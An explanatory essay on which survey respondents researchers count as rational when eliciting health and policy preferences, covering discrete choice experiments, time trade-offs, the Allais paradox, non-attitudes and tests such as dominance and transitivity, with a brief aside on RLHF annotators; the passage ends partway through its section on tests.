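# Which respondents to count as rational when eliciting human preferences

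## What do preference surveys ask, and why are some respondents left out?

A stated preference is one that a researcher infers from what a person says they would choose, rather than from a choice with real consequences. Economists and health researchers collect stated preferences when they can't learn what people want from what they buy, as with a year without pain. They describe some options, ask people to choose, and use the choices to estimate how much each feature of the options matters. Some respondents give answers that look unreasoned. They pick what seems the worse treatment, contradict themselves, or refuse to give up any amount of one good for any amount of another. Researchers often exclude these respondents from the analysis, reasoning that someone who has not thought about the question has not revealed a preference. But researchers usually see only the answer, which can look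 unreasoned simply because they did not expect it.

### Two ways of asking

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that share the same attributes at different levels, so that the researcher can estimate the weight of each attribute. Tinelli, Ozolins and colleagues (2012), in *What determines patient preferences for treating low risk basal cell carcinoma*, gave one to 183 patients with a common skin cancer, of whom 174 completed it. Each of its 16 questions set a version of surgery against a version of treatment with a cream, imiquimod, and added the standard free operation as a third option. A question with levels from the study could look like this:

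| | Cream | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of complete clearance | 70% | 98% |
| Side effects | Moderate irritation, burning, redness or weeping | Mild pain that does not disturb sleep |
| Appearance afterwards | No discolouration | Noticeable scar |
| Cost to you | £0 | £300 |

Neither option is better in every respect. A patient who picks the cream accepts a much lower chance of clearance and more irritation in exchange for better-looking skin and £300.

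The time trade-off values a state of health by asking how many years of life a person would give up to avoid it. In *Comparing EQ-5D-5L, PROPr, SF-6D and TTO utilities in patients*, people with chronic skin diseases imagined living exactly ten more years in their current health, then stated the most years they would give up to live the rest in full health. They could answer anything from none to all ten, in half-year steps. In *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago*, respondents instead made a series of choices between Life A, some number of years in full health, and Life B, ten years in a given illness. The length of Life A changed after each choice until they found the two lives equally good.

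### From answers to numbers

In a time trade-off, the value of an illness is the number of years in full health divided by the number of years in the illness that the respondent considers equally good (Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues, 2013, *Time trade-off*). Someone who thinks ten years in the illness are as good as seven healthy years gives the illness a value of 7/10, or 0.7, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Someone who would give up no time to avoid the illness gives it a value of 1, the same as full health.

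Choices between treatments need more machinery, because the patient never names a value. Researchers usually analyse them with a random utility model, in which each choice reflects a stable value for each option plus a random error. The stable part, V, is a sum of the option's attributes, each multiplied by its weight. The error stands for every influence that the researcher cannot observe, which might be a half-read line or a cousin who had the same operation. The respondent picks the option with the higher total. The OECD's *Discrete choice experiments*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, sets out the usual assumption about how the errors vary (independently, with an extreme-value distribution), and for two options A and B that assumption leads to the logit formula:

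P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

When the two values are equal, the chance of choosing A is one half. As the gap in A's favour grows, the chance approaches 1 but never reaches it.

The analyst then looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Tinelli and colleagues estimated an average weight of 0.109 for each percentage point of clearance and −0.0031 for each pound of cost. Compared with severe side effects, mild ones were worth 1.38 and moderate ones 0.839. Compared with a severe change in appearance, a normal appearance was worth 1.02 and a moderate change 0.54. The cream also got a constant of 2.87 and surgery one of 1.42, to account for anything beyond the listed attributes that made patients like them relative to the standard operation. In the question above, the cream scores 2.87 + 70 × 0.109 + 0.839 + 1.02 = 12.36, and surgery scores 1.42 + 98 × 0.109 + 1.38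 + 0.54 − 300 × 0.0031 = 13.09. Leaving the third option aside, the formula gives a patient with these weights a 32% chance of choosing the cream. If the cream cleared 90% of cancers instead of 70%, the chance would be 81%.

Dividing any weight by the cost weight converts it to a monetary value. The average patient valued an extra percentage point of clearance at about £35, and having mild rather than severe side effects at about £445.

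Surgery is the better option on these weights, but the model still predicts that such a patient will choose the cream 32% of the time. A surprising choice by itself is therefore weak evidence that anything went wrong.

### What the numbers decide

In Britain, time trade-off answers help determine which medicines the health service buys. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports interviews with a representative sample of UK adults about 102 states of health. The EQ-5D is a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression, and a "value set" converts a patient's answers into a single value like the 0.7 above. NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the National Health Service, uses these values to estimate cost effectiveness. Multiplying years of life by their value gives quality-adjusted life years, and in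 2026 NICE began to use thresholds of £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year gained.

Small differences in the answers can have a large effect on the cost a drug justifies. Suppose a drug raises patients' quality of life from 0.7 to 0.8 for ten years. Ignoring any discount for later years, that is one quality-adjusted life year, which would justify a cost of up to £25,000 to £35,000. If the public's answers had put the untreated illness at 0.75, the same drug would gain half as much and justify half the cost. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns that NICE's move to the new method could restrict access to some medicines, particularly those that improve life without extending it. He writes for the drug industry's trade association, which has an obvious interest, but the example above shows how this could happen.

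Governments also use discrete choice experiments in environmental policy. The OECD describes a 2014 survey of 1,200 Italians, who chose between pairs of plans for a new type of nuclear power station. The plans differed in waste, emissions, electricity bills, local public investment and distance from the respondent's city. Respondents could always choose neither plan, and about 23% did so every time.

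Developers of AI models also rely on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators are paid or invited to compare or rate a model's outputs. The developer fits a reward model that predicts those judgments, then trains the AI model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

### Five reasons for an odd answer

Researchers usually have a view in advance of what a sensible answer looks like. Tinelli and colleagues wrote down the direction they expected for each weight, such as a preference for lower cost and a higher chance of clearance, and took agreement with the fitted weights as support for the validity of the answers. The average weights agreed, but patients differed, and the fitted spread of weights implies that only 82% of them wanted a higher chance of clearance. Read literally, the other 18% saw no benefit in it or disliked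 it. Part of this is probably an artefact, since 82% is the share of a bell curve with the study's mean and spread that lies above zero, and a bell curve has a lower tail whether or not any patients belong there. Still, some respondents in most surveys do give answers of this sort, for several quite different reasons.

If a woman with a skin disease answers "none" to the ten-year question, the survey gives her disease a value of 1, whatever her reason for answering that way. She may have been careless and picked the first answer offered so that she could finish. She may have thought the researcher was asking whether she would like to die sooner. Such a misunderstanding is plausible, since 22% of patients in the skin-cancer study called the questionnaire difficult or extremely difficult. She may have meant six months and marked the line above by mistake. She may have had no opinion, because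 she had never thought of her remaining years as something to exchange, and chosen "none" because it committed her to least. Or she may have meant it, because she would rather live with the disease for ten years than lose a month with her children.

People like her, whom researchers call non-traders, are common. Attema and colleagues cite a review in which they made up 57% of respondents on average. Some researchers exclude them, though most do not. Attema and colleagues think exclusion is inappropriate here, because for some people the value of life approaches infinity, and researchers who measure the value of health in years of life have to expect such people. The other grounds for exclusion they list are that a respondent reports not having understood, gives every illness the same value, takes very few steps before settling on an answer, or gives a mild illness a lower value than a severe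 one. Only the first concerns the respondent's thinking, while the rest are patterns in the answers, each of which could result from more than one of the five reasons. The rule about mild and severe illnesses can remove up to half of a sample, and Attema and colleagues note that the people removed may just have been uncertain.

It is also unclear why some Italians chose neither nuclear plan all eight times. Many may well have meant a firm "no", since Italy had dropped its plans for nuclear power after the Fukushima accident and a referendum. But a bored respondent who ticked the same box every time would have given the same answers.

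### Having no opinion, and forming one on the spot

People sometimes report an opinion when they don't have one. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) provides the classic evidence, using a study that asked the same Americans the same political questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by coin toss. One possible explanation is that six people held a settled view and the other 14 guessed, with seven of them happening to give the same answer twice.

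People's first and second answers predicted their third equally well, which gave Converse a better argument for this picture than the low figure alone. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answer should have been the better predictor. He concluded that the public consisted largely of a stable core and a remainder who answered at random. This model fitted the data almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private enterprise in housing and electric power. Later researchers call the random answers non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who hold no opinion on the question. Converse considered the objection that the questions were badly written, but he found that people who had brought up a subject unprompted gave much steadier answers to the same questions about it.

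Converse's model also implies that consistent answers don't reliably separate people with real views from those who are guessing. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate held a real view on the private-enterprise question. If the other 80% chose between two sides at random, a quarter of them, or 20% of the electorate, would take the same side in all three interviews by chance. Roughly half of the people who looked perfectly consistent would therefore have been guessing, and Converse could estimate their number but not identify them.

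Non-attitudes also appear in the ratings that AI researchers collect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who rated the same short chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed this as a non-attitude because a routine greeting gives nobody a plausible basis for a preference. That seems right for a greeting, but it depends on the researchers' own idea of what a person could care about.

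They also argue that a random utility model does not distinguish having no preference from having a weak one. If annotators choose output A over output B 75% of the time, the logit formula converts this into a difference in value of about 1.1. The same 75% would appear if half of the annotators always chose A and the other half each tossed a coin.

Unstable answers do not always mean that respondents have no views, however. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews two decades of experiments suggesting that people often form a preference while answering, so that it depends on how the researcher asks the question. This is called a constructed preference. In one experiment, gamblers at a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The first offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a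 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the riskier one.

According to Slovic, this happens because the two tasks draw attention to different things. People who set a price start from the amount they could win and usually don't adjust it down far enough, whereas people who choose give more weight to the probabilities. Economists tried to eliminate the effect with larger stakes and clearer instructions, but it mostly persisted. It disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so people can learn to be consistent about bets. But survey respondents get no such training before they are asked to value ten years of illness or a wetland.

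When preferences are constructed, the difference between having no opinion and having a real one is less clear. The gamblers had money at stake and gave considered answers to both questions, but no fact about them determines which answer was the true one.

The case for exclusion depends on which of the five reasons explains the odd answer. A careless answer, or an answer to a misunderstood question, carries no information about what the person wants, so dropping it loses no preference. A slip spoils only one answer and is a poor reason to discard the other fifteen. Converse thought that people with no opinion on an issue should be excluded because they are not part of its public, but a health service will have to treat them whether or not they have thought about the value of a year in pain. If the odd answer was a real preference, exclusion removes what the survey was meant to find, and the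 remaining data match the researcher's expectations more closely than the public does. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with tests, such as offering a choice in which one option is at least as good in every respect and seeing who takes the other. But any of the five reasons could also explain a failed test.

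## What does it mean for a respondent's judgment to be rational?

A rationality standard is the rule a researcher uses to judge whether a respondent's answers are adequately reasoned. There are three kinds, and a respondent can pass one while failing another. Coherence standards require a person's answers to be consistent with one another. Content standards require particular preferences, such as wanting more health rather than less. Procedural standards require a person to have judged in good conditions, with the facts, enough attention and a calm mind, but they don't require any particular conclusion.

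### Coherence, content and procedure

Coherence is the easiest of these to defend. Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, report general agreement that rational choices should meet some elementary requirements of consistency. Economists usually begin with two requirements, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two options, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she prefers surgery to a cream, and the cream to radiotherapy, she also prefers surgery to radiotherapy. If she instead prefers radiotherapy to surgery, she would always prefer another treatment to the one she has, and she could pay a little for each of three swaps and end up with the treatment she started with.

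The case for transitivity is stronger than the case for completeness. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) sets out and criticises the philosopher Daniel Hausman's account, in which a preference is a person's comparison of how much she values two things, everything considered. If she values surgery more than the cream, and the cream more than radiotherapy, then she must value surgery more than radiotherapy. No such argument supports completeness. Hausman says only that preferences have to be complete if they are to settle every choice. A patient who can't say whether losing her sight would be worse than ten years of pain has not contradicted herself, and a survey that makes her pick one may be recording a non-attitude.

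Content standards concern what people want. Health economists expect respondents to prefer less pain, and usually also to give up some length of life to avoid it. The second expectation assumes that enough of one good can make up for the loss of any other. Non-traders, who refuse to give up any length of life, violate this assumption, but their preferences need not be incoherent. Suppose a man always prefers the longer of two lives and considers health only when they are equally long. His preferences are complete, because he can compare any two lives, and transitive, because his ranking never goes in a circle. A researcher who excludes him has to argue either that he wants the wrong thing or that his answers don't reflect what he wants.

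Monotonicity, the principle that more of a good thing is better, is only partly a matter of coherence. If a patient has said that she always prefers a higher chance of clearance, less irritation and a lower cost, whatever the rest of the treatment is like, and then picks a treatment that is worse on all three, she has contradicted herself. In most surveys, though, the researcher decides which direction is better on each attribute without asking her, so choosing the "worse" option contradicts her own preferences only if she agrees with the researcher. For example, anyone who treats extra years as a benefit will count ten years with severe dementia as better than eight, but a person who dreads that condition may choose eight for a good reason.

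Even tests that use money rely on an assumption of this sort. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, have to assume that people prefer more money to less before they can call one lottery better than another in every respect. Hardly anyone would object to that, so it is easy to miss that a monotonicity test assumes something about what people prefer. The assumption is easier to notice when the attribute is a scar or a year of life in a bad state.

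Procedural standards avoid this problem, since they don't mention what the person wants. In the best-known version, from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008), a bad decision is one that a person would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. No survey respondent meets that description, so researchers have to settle for good enough conditions, and it isn't always clear which conditions are good. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy. Hunger today is no reason in itself to want an unhealthy snack next week, but if the snack will arrive in the late afternoon, a hungry worker may have a better idea of what he will want then.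 People who have just had lunch would answer more calmly, but it isn't obvious that their answers would be more accurate.

### The gambles that Savage got wrong

The best-known quarrel over a coherence standard began over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, had come to present his axioms for expected utility theory. In this theory a person assigns a utility to every outcome, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Maurice Allais, a French economist who rejected the theory, asked Savage to make two choices between gambles. In the dollar version that Savage later published, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows:

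| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage had to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. He preferred Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as many people do. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. Write u for the person's utility. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means:

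u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.89 u($500,000) + 0.01 u($0)

Subtracting 0.89 u($500,000) from both sides leaves:

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0)

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means:

0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000) + 0.89 u($0)

Subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides leaves:

0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000)

The second and fourth lines contradict each other. The proof doesn't assume any particular attitude to risk, or even that the person likes money, so this is purely a failure of coherence.

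Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, lists four axioms from which expected utility follows: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means roughly that a small enough change in the probabilities never overturns a strict preference. It excludes someone who puts length of life before everything else, since he would refuse a one-in-a-billion risk of losing a year even in exchange for perfect health. This formal axiom therefore includes a version of the rule that no good takes absolute priority over all others. Independence means that if a person prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with some third lottery. The Allais choices violate independence. In each pair, the two gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and on the remaining tickets the choice between gambles 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between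 3 and 4.

Allais thought that a very prudent person would make these choices, and that the axiom was at fault. According to Mongin, later economists mistook his example for a report on how people behave, when Allais meant it as an argument about how a rational man would behave. His argument has some force. Anyone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain fortune, whereas someone who takes Gamble 4 was never offered one. If walking home with nothing feels worse in the first case, the two zeros in the proof are different outcomes with different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. But if this move were always allowed, nobody could be incoherent, because any two outcomes differ in some way. The philosopher John Broome's answer, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), is that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. That seems right, but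 it means that someone has to decide what a person may reasonably care about before coherence can be tested.

Savage kept the axiom and changed his mind about the gambles. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he explained that if the ticket turned out to be one of those from 12 to 100, his choice would make no difference in either situation. Only tickets 1 to 11 mattered, and in both situations they gave him the same choice between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the $500,000, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he still felt drawn to his first answers but believed he had corrected an error.

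Savage could have satisfied the axiom equally well by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, find that he changed his preference between two of the gambles by looking at them in a new way, not by arguing from the premise that rationality requires coherence. They accept this as a legitimate way for a person to correct himself, but deny that it allows anyone else to correct him, because an observer who knows only that a set of choices is incoherent doesn't know which choice is the mistake. A survey researcher who finds that a respondent's two answers conflict is in the same position. The respondent must give up at least one answer to be coherent, but the other may express exactly what she wants, and excluding her discards both.

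### What other people do when they reconsider

Savage was only one person, and he had a theory to defend, but the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a general version of what he did. As Dietrich and colleagues report it, a person's behaviour is rational for her if she does not want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. This definition is attractive because it lets each respondent judge her own rationality, but it also counts her as rational if she keeps her choice because she didn't understand the analysis.

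Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had already tried something similar in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a version of the Allais choices with imaginary money. Those who broke the axiom then read an argument for obeying it, those who obeyed it read an argument for Allais's answers, and everyone chose again. Few people changed their choices, and breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. A sample of 29 with no real money at stake is weak evidence, but the result has since held up with real payments and about five times as many people.

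Nielsen and Rehbeck reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first saw general rules, drawn with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries, and decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms, including transitivity and independence. Another six were their opposites, such as a rule that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked from earlier studies because people tended to break the axioms on them. Finally, participants saw each of their inconsistencies on the screen, with the rule they had selected beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.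 Any decision could be the one that determined their pay.

About 85% wanted the axioms to choose for them, while about 10% wanted the opposites of the axioms to. But people who selected an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not selected it, a difference that could easily be chance. The most popular axiom was dominance, the rule of taking the lottery that, for every prize level, gives the better chance of winning at least that much. Ninety per cent selected it, and 85% of those people then broke it at least once in four questions. So a respondent can fully agree with dominance and still fail a test of it, at least when the lotteries are as awkward as these.

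People violated the six axioms 468 times. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of these cases, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person would not maintain it once she understood what the axiom and her choices implied. Many of these violations were mistakes by that definition, but Nielsen and Rehbeck don't claim this for violations in general.

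The two experiments' results differ less than their conclusions do. The 47% is an average over very different axioms. People changed their choices to fit the axiom after 66% of transitivity violations, but after only 34% of violations of independence, the axiom that Slovic and Tversky studied. In 63% of the independence cases, people kept their original choices and either dropped the axiom or accepted the conflict. So in both experiments, most people who had violated independence kept their choices after seeing what was wrong with them.

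Differences in design probably explain some of the remaining gap. Slovic and Tversky put their argument to everyone who had broken the axiom, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck offered reconsideration only to people who had already asked for the rule. Slovic and Tversky also presented an argument for Allais's side and explained how each argument applied to the gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed an abstract rule with no argument against it, but their participants had chosen that rule themselves instead of hearing it from an experimenter. Tiredness may matter too. In a version of the experiment where choosing without the rule cost a dollar, people left 33% of conflicts unrevised at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last, so not every unrevised choice reflects careful thought.

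A follow-up with 500 people online tested only independence and its opposite, a rule that reverses your preference whenever a third lottery is mixed in. When people had selected independence and then broken it, they changed their gambles to fit the rule in 31% of violations. The figure was also 31% for people who had selected the opposite rule, which makes no sense as a principle. Some people seem to change their choices to fit whatever rule they selected. So revising a choice to fit an axiom is weak evidence that the axiom expresses what the person wants, at least in a sample that is not paying close attention.

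### Where does a norm get its authority?

Both experiments let ordinary respondents decide whether an axiom binds them. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended this view in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). He argued that norms of reasoning come only from ordinary people's intuitions, meaning their immediate, untutored inclinations to judge that something is so. A theorist collects these intuitions and finds the principles that fit them best, setting aside the few intuitions that don't fit. These principles state how people ought to reason and also describe an ability people already have. Mistakes in an experiment must then come from distraction, ignorance or a misleading question, much as a fluent speaker sometimes garbles a sentence. If people who understand the Allais gambles still choose 1 and 4, Cohen's approach suggests that the theorist should reconsider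 the axiom.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had attacked the method behind this view a year earlier, in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980). Their main example is the gambler's fallacy. Many people believe that black becomes more likely after a long run of red. They accept this both as a general principle and when judging particular spins, so their intuitions are consistent, but the principle is wrong. Stich and Nisbett found a nineteenth-century logic textbook that taught it. They proposed that a rule of inference is justified when it fits the considered practice of the people we regard as authorities on the subject.

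Deferring to experts makes sense for roulette, where a gambler who ignores them will lose money, but it helps much less with preferences. An oncologist can tell a patient how often a cream works, but nobody is an expert on how much she should mind a scar. Experts also don't always agree. In 1952, Savage and Allais were both leading authorities on the independence axiom, which Savage accepted and Allais rejected.

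Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for evidence about which norms are right that would not require choosing between the public and the experts. *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000) reviews studies in which people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability more often gave the textbook answer to reasoning problems. It builds on Slovic and Tversky's idea that the better people understand a sound axiom, the more readily they accept it. If the people who think hardest about a problem move towards a norm, that is some reason to believe the norm is right. On a few problems, however, the more able people were no more likely, or even less likely, to give the standard answer, and Stanovich and West took this as a reason to ask whether that answer was appropriate for those problems.

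Nielsen and Rehbeck's online data allow a small test of whether reflective people converge on independence. Participants answered ten questions of the kind where a wrong answer springs to mind and a moment's thought corrects it. Among those who had selected the axiom and broken it, low scorers changed their gambles 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. High scorers changed their gambles 27% of the time and dropped the axiom 30% of the time, so they showed no tendency to converge. They were also no more likely to select the axiom in the first place, after accounting for how well they understood the instructions. People who understood the instructions better were more likely to select independence and less likely to select its opposite, which partly supports Slovic and Tversky's idea. But many high scorers who had selected the axiom gave it up when they saw what following it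 would involve.

Convergence would be hard to interpret even if it were complete. People who score well on such tests have often had more schooling, and some of them will have been taught the textbook answer. Careful, educated people may also agree on matters of taste, such as wine, without everyone else being wrong. The inference from convergence works best in logic and probability, where answers can be correct or incorrect. A researcher has very little reason to call a non-trader irrational just because graduates trade more.

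### Choosing the judges before hearing them

John Rawls faced the same problem in ethics. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he wanted to test moral principles against people's judgments of particular cases, so he had to say whose judgments counted. Choosing people who already accepted the principles would have made the test worthless, so he described "competent moral judges" by four other characteristics. They have normal intelligence. They know the facts of the case and what a person of average intelligence can reasonably know about the world. They are reasonable, by which Rawls means that they follow the evidence, look for reasons on both sides, stay willing to reconsider, and try to allow for their own biases. Finally, they have a sympathetic knowledge of the human interests in conflict.

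None of these requirements refers to what the judge concludes, and Rawls says explicitly that neither a person's particular verdicts nor her principles may determine whether she is competent. This is a fairly pure procedural standard, which both a non-trader and Allais can meet. Sympathy is the requirement most open to abuse, because people may be tempted to infer that a person lacks sympathy when her verdict seems harsh.

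Rawls also restricts which of a competent judge's judgments to use, and one of these restrictions depends on what the judge concludes. The judge must not stand to gain from the outcome, must have looked into the facts, and must feel certain. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have reached the same one in similar cases. An unusual judgment fails this test however well the judge has reasoned. The stability requirement may be sensible in a search for principles that everyone could accept, but in a survey meant to find out how much people differ, it would exclude some of the differences.

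He also requires that a judgment not come from consciously applying a principle, because it could then provide no independent support for that principle. This would rule out many of the revised choices in Nielsen and Rehbeck's reconsideration experiment, because participants made them with the rule displayed on the same screen. Those choices may still be what the participants want, but they can't serve as evidence that the rule is a good one.

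Allais had a similar idea about risk, which he called the experimental definition of rationality. Mongin develops it into a proposal for experiments. Researchers would collect people's reflective judgments as well as their choices, use the judgments to identify a group of rational subjects, and then see which decision rule those subjects endorse. Mongin thinks their endorsement would give a rule a kind of authority that arguments about axioms cannot. It could do so only if researchers identified the rational group without using the rule. If subjects had to obey the independence axiom to count as rational, the group's support for it would be guaranteed.

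Philosophers had a version of this argument about their own surveys. Experimental philosophers ask the public about imaginary cases, such as whether a character knows something or acted intentionally, and compare the answers with what philosophers claim "we" would say. Antti Kauppinen objected in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy* (2007) that such claims are about what competent users of a concept would say in good conditions, based only on the concept's meaning. A quick answer on a form doesn't show whether the person met those conditions. Kauppinen thought researchers would have to talk with people and ask for their reasons to find out, as some health researchers have done with respondents who failed their tests. The risk is that researchers will keep judging people who disagree with them to be confused.

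In *The Past and Future of Experimental Philosophy* (2007), Thomas Nadelhoffer and Eddy Nahmias replied for the experimental philosophers that experiments can investigate whether people understood a case or answered it in poor conditions, for example by checking comprehension. This seems to be the better position, provided that the checks concern the story and not the verdict. Asking whether the character in the story had seen the clock is a fair test of attention, but excluding respondents who say he really knew the time assumes an answer to the question being studied.

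### Is there a rational preference underneath?

So far the argument has assumed that when someone answers badly, there is a better answer she would have given. Infante and colleagues, borrowing a term from Hausman, call the attempt to recover it preference purification. The economist treats incoherent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without them, and uses that as the measure of what is good for her. One of their examples is a proposal for physicians treating an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, and her answers don't fit expected utility theory. The physicians would estimate from the survey how much she overweights small probabilities and dislikes losses, replace those estimates with the values the theory prescribes, and choose her treatment accordingly. She may be better off, but her treatment would be based on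 preferences she never expressed.

Infante and colleagues object that removing a person's errors may not leave coherent preferences. They imagine a man called Joe in a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. If Joe had the intelligence of Einstein, a perfect memory, complete self-control and every published fact about nutrition, the position of the cream cake might stop affecting him, but these advantages don't guarantee it. He could know everything about cake and fruit, have no settled ranking of the two, and want whichever is displayed more prominently. Purifying his preferences by removing errors assumes that he has an inner self with stable, coherent preferences, and no psychologist has shown that such a self exists.

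They don't deny that people make mistakes. If two companies sell the same gas and a customer chooses the more expensive tariff, he has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively and he presumably wants to pay less. Other cases have no such ranking. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Being given the mug first is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but as with the Las Vegas gamblers and their bets, the inconsistency doesn't show which answer is wrong.

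Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, two economists in the tradition under attack, avoid much of this objection because their approach does not require people to have a complete, hidden ranking of the options. They would discard choices that people made when they could not attend to or process the information properly. If the remaining choices agree however the question is put, the economist respects them. If they conflict, the economist accepts that there is no answer. Suppose one student had both of the mug valuations. Under either description, she prefers the mug to $2 and prefers $8 to the mug, but between about $3 and $7 she has no clear preference. Infante and colleagues consider the criterion rather unhelpful when few choices have been discarded, since it can leave many options unranked.

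That is a serious drawback for someone who wants a single number from every respondent, but some respondents may not have one. If a survey asked each person about the mug both ways and kept only those who gave the same value twice, its average would be precise but would come only from people whom the wording had not affected. The others would also have preferences about mugs, only less exact ones, and there is no reason to expect the average to be right for them.

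## How are respondents tested, and how often do the tests err?

Researchers can't watch a respondent reason. Those who worry about bad answers usually add a question that they think any careful person would answer in a particular way, or they look for odd patterns afterwards. Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, examined 112 experiments published in 2015 and found at least one such test in 49% of them. The main tests differ a good deal in how easily someone can pass by luck:

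| Test | How a respondent fails | Chance of failing for someone who answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Chooses an option that is worse on at least one attribute and better on none | 50% |
| Repeated choice | Answers the same question differently the second time | 50% |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A | 25% |
| Ordering in a time trade-off | Gives a severe illness a higher value than a milder one | Slightly under 50% |
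| Attention check | Ignores an instruction to pick one of five answers | 80% |
| Completion time | Finishes faster than a limit the researcher sets | Depends on speed, not on the answers |

The first three rows assume two options per question.

### What each test asks

The dominance test is the most common of these in health research, and 28 of the 112 experiments had one. A patient might be asked to choose between two operations with the same scar and chance of success, one of which hurts less and costs less. *Detecting dominance in stated choice data* (Bliemer, Rose and Chorus, 2017) shows that an analyst can write such a question knowing only whether people want more or less of each attribute. A computer can then find every question in which one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute. If the analyst doesn't know which direction people prefer for an attribute, she can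 leave it out of the comparison.

Failing a single test can exclude all of a respondent's answers. In a Danish travel study from 2004, each respondent made nine choices between journeys that differed in time and cost. In the sixth choice, one journey dominated the other, and the researchers deleted every answer from anyone who picked the dominated journey.

Designers create some dominance tests by accident, because combining attribute levels at random often produces questions with a dominant option. Bliemer and colleagues calculate that this happens in 89% of questions when there are three options and three attributes with three levels each. Of the 28 tests that Tervonen and colleagues found, three were unintentional.

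The repeated-choice test relies on people with real preferences giving the same answer twice, but a random utility model doesn't imply that they will. The typical skin-cancer patient in Tinelli and colleagues' study had a 32% chance of choosing the cream over surgery in one possible question. If that patient answered the question twice, with a fresh random error each time, the answers would differ with probability 2 × 0.32 × 0.68, or 44%. Someone tossing a coin would change answers 50% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes this patient from someone answering at random. Real people may be more consistent than this, because some of what the model treats as error, such as the influence of a cousin's bad experience, is the same both times. The test works better when one option is far more attractive than the other, but it is then close to a dominance test.

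A transitivity test needs three questions, which compare A with B, B with C, and A with C. Only two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular, so a respondent who answers by coin toss passes three times out of four. Only one of the 112 experiments used this test.

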